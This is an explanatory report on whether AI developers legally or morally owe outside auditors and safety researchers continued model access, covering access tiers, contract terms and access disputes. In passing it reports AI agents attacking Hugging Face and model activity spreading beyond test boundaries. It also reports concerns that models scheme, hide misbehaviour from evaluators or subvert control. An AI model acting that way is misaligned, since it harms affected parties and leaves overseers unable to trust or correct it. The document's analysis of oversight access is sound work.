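# Whether AI developers owe continued access to outside auditors and safety researchers

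## What outside evaluators are given and how it ends

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI models test them internally and also let some outsiders test them. An outside evaluator is an auditor, testing body or safety researcher who assesses a developer's models or practices and is not its employee. Some evaluators only send questions to a public product, while a few work in the developer's offices and read its training records. Developers grant most of this access by choice, and in 2026 it proved unreliable. The British government's testing institute temporarily lost some of its access, and the research organization Apollo Research complained that OpenAI was giving it less than agreed. Whether a developer owes an evaluator anything in such a case depends first on what access it granted, which document granted it, and how the access ended.

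### Who the evaluators are and why developers admit them

Some evaluators are government bodies. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Among private bodies, the nonprofit METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Other evaluators are companies, such as Goodfire, which builds tools for reading a model's internal workings. Many evaluators can test the same model. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and the company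 Pattern Labs among its outside testers, and said that such testers had received its model o3 before launch.

Academics and small research groups usually have much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Some of these groups also want to use the models to speed up their own safety work. The forum post *Model access for third-parties*, from mid-2026, is mainly about this use, which one commenter distinguishes from access for studying the models. Researchers who want an assistant need the strongest model at a price they can afford, while those investigating whether that model is dangerous may need access to its internals or a version that never refuses.

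OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the company's reasons for admitting outside evaluators: they check its safety claims, catch blind spots, and protect it from merely confirming what it already believes. Outside evaluation also has commercial value, because customers, insurers and governments have reason to distrust a company that, as Brundage and colleagues put it, grades its own homework. An outside report gives them evidence from someone other than the seller. Companies also respond to pressure. OpenAI's promise of deeper access in September 2026 followed the disclosure that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also tied its new assessments to commitments under an agreement with the White House.

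Developers who limit outside access point to its drawbacks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, name two: an evaluator might leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. They think protections used in other industries can probably address both. Still, the concern about outside access has some basis. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that model activity had spread beyond the intended boundaries during recent cybersecurity tests by two outside partners, some of them run with safeguards deliberately lowered.

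### Forms of access, from shallow to deep

In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, access covers at least what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. They grade the first of these on a scale. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside, such as the model's probabilities for possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal activity in full and train the model further. An evaluator can have good access in one respect and poor access in another. Apollo and the UK institute, for example, were both trusted testers but had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

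The shallowest form of access is the public API, through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. Anyone with an account can use it, and the developer can change it or switch it off. Charnock and colleagues point out that guardrails on the public version may hide the model's real abilities, that limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for sound statistics, and that any danger comes to light only after the public already has the model. Researcher credits cover some or all of the cost of using the API. They make larger experiments affordable but don't give researchers deeper access to the model.

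Some evaluators are given pre-release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For o3, OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints and then the final candidates for launch. Testing at this stage can still change the decision to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the last checkpoint is still too late, and that it could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

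A tester may also need a model without its safeguards. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block others, so a tester learns little from a refusal about what the model could do if those protections failed. "Helpful-only" models answer any request, including harmful ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received API access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version, and to the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also told METR about misbehavior it had found during internal use. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehavior was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught it. But it warned that if later models appear to misbehave less, they may only have learned to hide it better, and that no ordinary pre-release test can distinguish this from real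 improvement without deep access to internal systems.

Weight access means possessing or inspecting a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. With the weights on its own machines, an evaluator can retrain the model, examine its internals, and repeat an experiment years later. Developers of closed models can usually allow some of this without handing over the weights, by providing an interface that lets the evaluator run white-box tools on the developer's servers. This hardly affects the experiment, but it leaves the developer able to cut off access.

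The deepest form of access is embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work with a developer's internal systems, staff and records, usually on site. METR tried a brief version after the Hugging Face incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the first lasting two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a larger pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible.

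Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting control. METR examines misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce reviews the quality of the company's alignment tests. None of them has quite the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, meaning access comparable to that of OpenAI's own staff who do similar work. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards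 for embedded assessment exist yet.

Deeper access does not always last longer. An evaluator embedded at the developer sees far more than someone who has downloaded an openly released model, but the developer can end the embedded evaluator's access by canceling a badge.

### The documents that grant access

An ordinary API user has only the terms of service, which every customer accepts on opening an account. The developer writes these terms alone and commonly reserves the right to suspend accounts and to change or withdraw the product. A researcher with credits is also subject to the research program's rules, which typically set out who can receive credits, for what work and up to what amount.

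Government institutes often work under a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what two bodies intend to do together, often worded so that neither is legally bound. The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, used similarly loose language in a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee chair, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", which could mean either contracts or customary practice.

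Private evaluators with deeper access negotiate their own agreements. Brundage and colleagues call these bespoke contracts and note that the public rarely sees the terms. OpenAI did publish excerpts in 2025. They require the evaluator to get written approval before publishing research, and to keep confidential both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. The excerpts cover only confidentiality and publication, and none of them specifies how long access lasts or on what grounds OpenAI may end it. Because the terms are confidential, an evaluator who loses access may not be free to quote them. Apollo Research negotiated better terms for its 2026 pilot. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

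OpenAI also says it offers all its third-party assessors money or API credits as compensation, and that some decline. No payment depends on the result.

A signed agreement may come with unwritten understandings. METR had a standard nondisclosure agreement for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to approve the report. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report for confidential material and not interfere with METR's conclusions. METR reported that OpenAI kept to this understanding, but would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

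The last category is public statements, such as blog posts, testimony or an executive's message on social media. These reach the widest audience and usually have the least detail. Several documents can cover the same evaluator. For example, a chief executive may promise access like an employee's while the signed agreement lists particular models and dates. Anyone judging a dispute has to collect all the documents and work out which one granted the access that the evaluator no longer has.

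### Five ways access ends

The bluntest way to end access is to suspend the evaluator's account. The developer disables the login or API key, usually on the ground that the evaluator broke the rules. Safety testers are unusually at risk of suspension because testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack requires asking it for that help, and an automated system may have no information beyond the request. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which are promises not to sue or suspend researchers for good-faith testing within agreed limits.

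When a developer retires a model, it stops serving that version to everyone, mostly to free computing capacity for newer ones. Outside evaluators keep their accounts but can no longer test the retired model. Results that no one can reproduce are less useful, so Charnock and colleagues stress continued access to superseded models. That access lets independent groups repeat tests and makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

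A developer can withhold its next model from an evaluator without revoking any permission it has already given. This happened to the UK institute in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving the institute a pre-release test. Anthropic had never left the institute out before, and similar American bodies had access. The company said that no organization outside the United States had the model. Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, a British official confirmed to Bloomberg in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October, Britain announced that testing before release would go ahead. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when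 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked whether this would last, he said that those who rely on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode complicates any claim against the developer because a government made part of the decision.

Narrowing of scope is harder to prove, because the evaluator still has some access. In early December 2026 Alex Meinke of Apollo said publicly that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had committed to. He had understood the whole assessment to cover one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access, that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI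 refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether OpenAI withdrew access or the two had never agreed on what access it would give. The agreement allows either reading. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, though it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

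An evaluator's access can also narrow without any decision about that evaluator. If a new model has stricter filters, the evaluator can do less with the same account. A safety researcher commenting on *Model access for third-parties* complained that cybersecurity safeguards had become a "huge issue" for their group's work on current Claude models.

Access that expires ends without anyone revoking it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's first engagement six weeks, with a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks intended for early 2027. An evaluator on a short term has to think about renewal while still writing its findings.

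A developer has less control over ending access once an evaluator has downloaded a model's weights. It can refuse to release the next model, but it cannot disable a file on someone else's computer. If the license can be terminated, say after a breach, further use may be unlawful and the developer can go to court, but the model will keep running in the meantime. With API access, the developer can cut off the evaluator first, leaving the evaluator to seek a remedy.

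### Three meanings of "owe"

Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described watching outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why the talks were happening at all when Altman had already publicly committed to giving access. The question assumes that the pledge created an obligation, though lawyers would ask who could enforce it.

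A developer may owe access in the sense that an evaluator can legally enforce it. The evaluator's claim would rest on a contract or on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets courts enforce a promise without a contract when someone reasonably relied on it. The evaluator can sue, and a court may award money or, less often, order the developer to provide access.

The duty may instead be owed to the public and enforced by a regulator. A law might require a developer to have its models independently tested and let an authority fine it if it does not. An evaluator denied access by the developer can complain to the authority, but may have no right to do the testing itself.

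Some duties are only moral. A developer that breaks one may deserve blame and lose staff, customers or reputation, but no court or agency will make it reopen an evaluator's account. People often shift between these meanings of "duty" in the same argument, so they need to say which one they mean whenever the difference matters.

Three legal terms come up throughout. Consideration is what each side gives or promises in exchange for the other's promise, and common-law courts generally require it to treat a promise as a contract. Reliance is spending money or giving something up because one trusted a promise. Notice is the warning one side gives the other before ending or changing an arrangement.

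### An invented case

A developer tells a nonprofit in writing that it will give the nonprofit API access to each of its frontier models for twelve months. The nonprofit hires three researchers at $15,000 a month each and spends $60,000 on test equipment. In the fifth month, the developer ends the access on seven days' notice.

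## Checking whether a contract requires access to continue

The developer in this case made its promise in writing, but not every written promise is a contract. It helps to check, in order, whether the two sides agreed to be bound, whether each gave something in exchange, which models and what kind of access the agreement covers, how long it runs, and who may end or change it. The right to end the agreement usually decides the matter, since a developer that reserved a right to stop providing access does not break its promise by stopping. But an evaluator's claim can fail at an earlier step, for instance because the evaluator never had an agreement.

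### Reading the documents in order

Courts decide whether two sides agreed by asking what their words and conduct would have meant to a reasonable outsider. A signed contract is the clearest evidence, though an exchange of emails can be enough if the people who wrote them had authority to make the agreement. A memorandum that describes the cooperation as voluntary is usually not enough. The evaluator also has to know which of the developer's companies it dealt with, because identical terms could lead to different rulings on the same complaint under different laws. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area contracts with an Irish subsidiary under Irish law and arbitrates in Dublin. Customers elsewhere contract with the American company under California law and arbitrate in San Francisco.

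Payment is the clearest form of consideration, but an evaluator that pays nothing may still provide it by promising to keep secrets or to let the developer approve a report before publication. The agreement excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 contain both promises. A researcher who receives free credits and only has to obey the usage rules is in a weaker position, because a court could treat the credits as a conditional gift. Under English law, the developer can avoid this problem by making its promise in a deed, a formal type of signed document that is binding even if the other side gives nothing in return.

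The next step is to check which models and kinds of access the contract covers. Anthropic's terms let a customer use "the Services", meaning its API and other offerings under the same terms, but don't list any model, so Anthropic can retire one version of Claude while the customer's access to the Services continues. A right to use the ordinary API also doesn't include early checkpoints, a model that never refuses or the raw chain of thought, so an evaluator who needs these has to find a document that grants them.

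The agreement, an order form, or an email about a particular project may state how long access lasts. If these conflict, the reader has to know which one prevails. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, override the company's Services Agreement or any "other agreement you have with us" about use of its services. That wording is broad enough to cover an evaluator's negotiated contract, unless the contract excludes it.

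The terms also depend on the type of account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to personal ChatGPT accounts, while separate business terms govern the API. Anthropic also separates its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) from its commercial terms. A researcher testing a model through a personal subscription may have less protection than an API customer. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, notes that OpenAI's terms for individuals do not guarantee advance notice of suspension.

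### What the standard terms allow

Most evaluators who use the public API had no part in writing its terms. The table compares the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the license for Llama 4, a model whose weights Meta lets people download. The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 Services Agreement. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, whose *OpenAI Business Terms* lists much the same grounds for suspension in that version.

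| | OpenAI, Services Agreement (May 2025) | Anthropic, commercial terms | Google, general API terms (November 2021) | Meta, Llama 4 license (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Legal requirement, breach of the agreement or policies, security emergency | Security risk, breach of the rules, legal bar, material rise in cost, loss of a vendor | Separate policy allows suspension for misuse of generative AI | No technical means of suspending a downloaded copy |
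| Termination by the developer | Material breach not cured within 30 days, or the customer's insolvency or closure | Any reason on 30 days' notice; breach not cured within 30 days; at once if the law forbids the service | Any reason, at any time | Breach of the license; the user must then delete the weights |
| Changes | Updates to the service, with notice if they materially reduce its functions | New terms 30 days after posting or notice, sooner if the law changes | New terms usually at least 30 days after posting | No general right to rewrite the license for a copy already taken |
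| Retirement of a model | Shutdown dates on a public web page | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, in 2025 documentation | Shutdown dates in the Gemini documentation | Existing copies keep working |

Anthropic may end the agreement "at any time for convenience" with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement did not give OpenAI this right. An evaluator who bought a fixed year of service under it therefore had a reasonable claim to the whole year, although OpenAI could decline to renew.

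OpenAI could still change what the service included. If an update materially reduced its functions, OpenAI had to email the customer, who then had five business days to choose to leave on 30 days' notice. That does little for an evaluator who wants to stay. The agreement gave even less protection to users of beta services, which OpenAI could change at any time without notice. A developer could easily argue that an unreleased model offered for testing is a beta service.

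Suspension can come much faster than termination. Anthropic promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension and to restore access once the customer has fixed the cause, and it accepts no liability for resulting losses. Most of its grounds for suspension have little to do with safety research, but testers run a serious risk of breaching the usage policy. Google's policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, also lets the company "suspend or terminate your access to our generative AI services" for violations. A tester who broke the rules without a written exemption has little basis for objecting.

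Researcher programs subsidize access but do little to secure it. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits that expire after twelve months. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives credits for work on AI safety and alignment, and Google runs a program for academics who use Gemini. The expiry date on OpenAI's credits limits how long a researcher can spend them, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model will remain available until then.

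### Why a right to stop usually defeats the claim

A claim for breach of contract requires a broken promise. If a developer promises access until it gives 30 days' notice, and then gives that notice because it disliked the evaluator's last report, it has kept its promise, though its motive may be discreditable. If it gives only ten days' notice, the evaluator can usually recover only for the missing twenty days, because the developer could lawfully have ended access after 30 days.

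Limits on liability further reduce what an evaluator could recover. Anthropic excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost data and the cost of substitute services, and caps most other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI's agreement had a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and willful misconduct. An evaluator who used only free credits may have paid nothing, so the cap could be zero. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury, but it left in place limits on damages for a pure breach of contract.

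The evaluator might answer that a promise the developer can drop at will is illusory, meaning that it commits the developer to nothing. But winning this argument would leave the evaluator with no promise to enforce. Courts also tend to avoid finding promises illusory, and a duty to give even 30 days' notice is normally enough of a commitment to support a contract.

Good faith is a more promising reply, within limits. Under California law, every contract includes an implied duty not to unfairly deprive the other side of its benefits. But in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), the state's supreme court held that this duty cannot forbid what the contract expressly permits. When a tenant asked to sublet, the landlord ended the lease to profit from the higher rent itself. The landlord won because the lease expressly allowed this.

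California courts make an exception and add a duty of good faith if a contract would otherwise be illusory, meaning that it binds one party to nothing. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), Warner declined to license recordings by the singer Tom Waits, and its contract let it refrain from marketing them. An appeal court refused to add the duty because Warner had already paid for the rights, so the contract was not illusory. An evaluator faces the same obstacle if the developer has given something else of value, such as a fee.

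A duty of good faith has more effect if the developer's right to cut off access depends on a judgment. Anthropic may suspend an account if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking its rules. Suppose the company approved a series of cyberattack tests in writing, then suspended the evaluator for running them a day after receiving a critical report. The evaluator could argue that the stated belief was unreasonable. It would have a much weaker case if the company had instead given 30 days' notice and no reason.

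If the contract sets no term and says nothing about ending it, the law usually requires reasonable notice before either side ends it. Under section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for sales of goods, an open-ended contract for repeated deliveries is valid for a reasonable time. Either side may then end it, normally with reasonable notice. A clause that waives notice is invalid if its effect would be unconscionable. API access is a service, so the section applies only by analogy. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach to other contracts in *Consolidated Theatres v. Theatrical Stage Employees Union* (1968), saying that an open-ended contract usually lasts at least a reasonable time, after which either side may end it on reasonable notice.

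English law reached a similar position on licenses in *Winter Garden Theatre v Millennium Productions* (1947). A company had permission to stage productions in a London theatre. It could leave on a month's notice, but the agreement had no term on when the owners could make it leave. The company argued that it could stay for as long as it kept to the terms. The House of Lords held that the owners could end the license if they gave the company a reasonable time to withdraw, and accepted that the roughly one month they had given was enough.

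An evaluator could use *Winter Garden* against a developer who switched off access overnight under a contract with no termination clause. How much notice is reasonable would depend on the work. A week might be enough for a small set of API queries, while a team partway through a long experiment could argue for more time to save its data and finish. But the doctrine gives the evaluator time to wind down, not permanent access, and it adds little if the contract already specifies 30 days' notice.

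### When a developer can revoke a license to weights

A license gives someone permission to do what the owner could otherwise prevent. In American copyright law, an owner can generally withdraw a nonexclusive license it gave for free, but if the user gave something in return (consideration), the owner can usually withdraw the license only as its terms allow. The federal appeals court for California applied that rule in *Asset Marketing Systems v. Gagnon* (2008) when it held that a client who had paid a programmer for custom software could keep using it after their relationship ended.

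The question of payment is less clear when the download is free. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over open-source software for model railroads, another federal appeals court recognized that an author may gain economically from sharing code for free, for instance through reputation and other people's improvements. That reasoning would help someone who downloaded weights and accepted the license's conditions. However, no court has settled whether copyright protects trained weights. If it does not, Meta would have to rely more on the license as a contract.

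The wording of a license may settle whether access must continue. Meta can end the Llama 4 license for breach, and the license also ends if the user brings certain intellectual property claims against Meta over the model. Because the license specifies these grounds, a user who complies has a good argument that Meta cannot end it without cause. The license also incorporates an acceptable use policy that Meta keeps on its website. Meta and a user could disagree about whether a later version of that policy applies to someone who had already downloaded the weights.

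The Apache 2.0 license, which OpenAI chose for the open-weight gpt-oss models it released in 2025, describes its copyright license as perpetual and irrevocable, although users who breach its conditions can still face a legal claim. When a developer instead lends weights under a confidential research agreement, that agreement may allow the developer to demand them back at any time, even from the evaluator's own machines. A license to existing weights does not oblige a developer to publish its next model.

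### Two companies that went to court over access

PeopleBrowsr, a social analytics company, depended on the Firehose, Twitter's complete stream of public posts. According to its complaint, it paid Twitter more than $1 million a year for the data (Courthouse News). In 2012 Twitter did not want to renew the direct agreement and offered the data through its official resellers, Gnip and DataSift (The Next Web, 2013). PeopleBrowsr refused and sued on November 27, 2012. Its chief executive, Jodee Rich, said in a blog post that the company had relied on Twitter's "promise of openness" when it invested millions of dollars (RTTNews, *People Browsr Wins Temporary Restraining Order Against Twitter*).

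PeopleBrowsr's claims rested on more than a promise to supply the data forever. *PeopleBrowsr, Inc. et al v. Twitter, Inc* (Chen, 2013), a federal court order, lists intentional interference with contractual relations first. PeopleBrowsr argued that Twitter was wrongly disrupting its deals with customers who expected products built on the Firehose. It also sued under a California business statute.

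A San Francisco judge ordered Twitter to keep the Firehose open to PeopleBrowsr at least until a hearing on January 8, 2013, according to Search Engine Journal. Twitter then moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about federal antitrust law. Judge Edward Chen disagreed and sent it back to state court on March 6. MediaPost's *Twitter Loses Round In Firehose Lawsuit* reported that he also let PeopleBrowsr recover its costs of fighting the transfer. The companies settled that April. PeopleBrowsr kept its direct access until the end of 2013 and then had to move to a reseller.

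PeopleBrowsr gained about a year of access, but no court decided that Twitter owed it continued access. A temporary order preserves the existing position while the parties argue, and it depends heavily on whether the party seeking it would suffer harm that money could not repair later. PeopleBrowsr could point to customers it was about to disappoint. An evaluator might argue that the chance to test a model before release is lost once the model is public, but it would still need a plausible legal claim, however urgent the deadline.

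hiQ Labs had even less of an agreement to rely on. It collected public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In May 2017 LinkedIn demanded that it stop, and hiQ sued. Its claims included interference with contracts, unfair competition and promissory estoppel, and it asked for a ruling that it was not breaking the federal law against computer hacking. That August Chen, who would have been familiar with the problem from PeopleBrowsr's case, ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ while the lawsuit continued.

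An appeals court upheld the interim order in 2019. In 2021 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of a new decision on the hacking law. The appeals court upheld the order again in April 2022. These rulings dealt mainly with whether LinkedIn could use that law to keep hiQ away from public pages. They did not establish a contractual duty to supply data, and the contract dispute was eventually resolved in LinkedIn's favor.

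On November 4, 2022, Chen found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by using contractors who logged in to it (Proskauer, 2022). He left open whether LinkedIn had waived its right to enforce those terms. hiQ had discussed scraping openly at conferences that LinkedIn executives attended, and LinkedIn had perhaps waited too long to act (Orrick, 2022). A month later the parties ended the case with the *Stip. & Prop. Consent Judgment & Permanent Injunction* (2022), which entered judgment against hiQ for $500,000. Both sides gave up their rights to appeal. hiQ was defunct by then, according to *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (Neuburger, 2022).

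The waiver argument is the part of the case most useful to evaluators. A developer that has watched someone run forbidden tests for two years, and discussed the results with them, may have trouble calling the same tests a breach. Anthropic's terms make waiver harder to prove by providing that delay in using a right does not waive it. Even a successful waiver argument would only defeat the accusation of breach, and Anthropic could still end the account on 30 days' notice.

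### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

Anthropic distinguished commercial use from safety testing when it withdrew OpenAI's API access in August 2025. WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also used Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in breach of its terms. Under those terms, customers may not use the service to build a competing product or train competing models. OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate each other's systems and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

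Anthropic told WIRED that it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month the two competitors published results from tests they had run on each other's models. But the assurance came from a spokesperson, and Anthropic published no terms for the continued access. OpenAI would have needed more than that to show that a contract guaranteed it access to a particular model or for a particular period. The episode is better evidence that a developer can choose to separate safety testing from commercial use.

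### Whether a standing arrangement covers the next model

The UK AI Security Institute had long tested models before their release when Anthropic left it out of the test of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Whether Anthropic broke an agreement depends on what the two had agreed about future models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that neither side had said the relationship was over. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic.

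The public descriptions point to voluntary cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, describes the institute's testing before and after release as "voluntary collaboration" with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to "voluntary agreements" with the British and American institutes. A company can enter a contract voluntarily, so the word does not rule out a binding duty. But a claimant would want much stronger wording before arguing that a company had committed to provide every future model.

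OpenAI's account contains some evidence of a continuing exchange. The British institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI described this as ongoing work not tied to one launch. The institute received prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. It gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. But an agreement to keep improving safeguards together need not include a right to see each new model before its public release.

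Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the September letter to Parliament from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. He wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that its "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He did not say that Anthropic had broken an agreement, and testing a range of models does not mean testing every release. On this account, the institute lost access when it did not get to test Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic did not necessarily breach an agreement.

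The European Union had a similar experience. In late May 2026, Anthropic proposed letting the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use its Mythos model, and months of talks about the type and scope of access followed. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that by September the agency was testing Mythos 5 but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA's permission to use one version evidently did not extend to the next.

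Politico reported on September 24 that the American government's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic did not confirm this, but said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the American government to expand access to more domestic and international partners.

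If the institute had held a firm contract, the difference between a request and a legal order would have mattered. On June 12, 2026, the US commerce secretary sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend service, or end the agreement immediately, if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to provide the service. Such a directive would clearly qualify. The September reports describe a request, which would be a much weaker excuse for breaking a contract.

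The administration withdrew the request the following month, according to an October 11 Telegraph story that The Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal removed an obstacle but did not oblige any developer to share a model. A standing arrangement would create that obligation only if it covered future models and required the developer to supply them before release. No public document shows that the institute had such a term.

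### The invented case under contract law

The nonprofit in the invented case has a better document than any the UK institute has made public. The developer promised in writing to provide each of its frontier models for twelve months, so the promise covers models released during that year. It probably doesn't cover models before release, because the developer offered ordinary API access and didn't mention early testing. Someone may also have to decide which models count as frontier.

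The nonprofit's contract claim is weakest on consideration, meaning what it promised in return for access. If it promised to report vulnerabilities to the developer first, or to show the developer drafts before publication, the two sides probably have a contract. With a fixed term and no clause allowing early termination, the developer broke that contract when it ended access in the fifth month, despite giving seven days' notice. The nonprofit could claim the cost of comparable access for the remaining seven months or so, if it can buy any. The value of the research it could not do is much harder to prove. A court might order the developer to restore access, but common-law courts usually prefer to award money.

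The result changes if the nonprofit also accepted standard terms like Anthropic's when it opened its API account. The developer would argue that those terms let it end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The nonprofit would reply that the specific twelve-month promise should override the general terms. But Anthropic's terms require both parties to sign any such amendment, so a letter signed only by the developer might not be enough.

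If the standard terms prevailed, the developer would still have given 23 days less notice than they require. The three researchers cost $45,000 a month, or about $1,500 a day, so the nonprofit's loss would be roughly $34,500 if the researchers had no other work during those days. The developer would probably argue that this is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude, and that the cap limits any award to the fees the nonprofit paid, which could be nothing for access on free credits.

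If the nonprofit gave nothing in exchange for the promise, its contract claim fails, however clearly the developer committed to twelve months of access. The nonprofit would then have to argue promissory estoppel, claiming that it hired the researchers and bought the equipment because it relied on the promise.

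## Testing a claim that the evaluator relied on a promise

American courts usually test such a claim against section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. The Restatement is not a statute, but many state courts have adopted this section. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints the section with part of the official commentary. The evaluator has to prove that the developer made a promise, that the developer should reasonably have expected the evaluator to act on it, that the evaluator did so, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice. The evaluator doesn't have to prove that it gave the developer anything in return.

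### A promise definite enough to enforce

Many claims fail at the start because the promise is vague. According to *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* (O'Scannlain, 2009), a federal appeals ruling, most states require the promise to be as clear as one that could serve as an offer in an ordinary contract. An evaluator who claims a promise of access therefore needs evidence of who would receive it, to which models, in what form and for how long. The letter in the invented case covers all four points, while an email about looking forward to "working together on future models" covers none.

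A promise can be definite without settling every detail. In *Aceves v. U.S. Bank* (2011), a homeowner claimed that her bank had promised to work with her on changing her loan if she stopped seeking bankruptcy protection. A California appeal court let her claim go ahead, although the bank had never promised particular new terms. By the same reasoning, a developer that promised to negotiate over access to its next model might owe compensation if it then refused to negotiate, but it would not owe the access itself.

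An express disclaimer is the developer's easiest defense. O'Scannlain noted that a company can avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound, so a sentence like "this is not a commitment" may be enough. Phrases like "at our discretion" and "where feasible" also weaken the evaluator's claim. If the developer reserved a right to withdraw access, the evaluator may still have a promise of access, but only until the developer uses that right.

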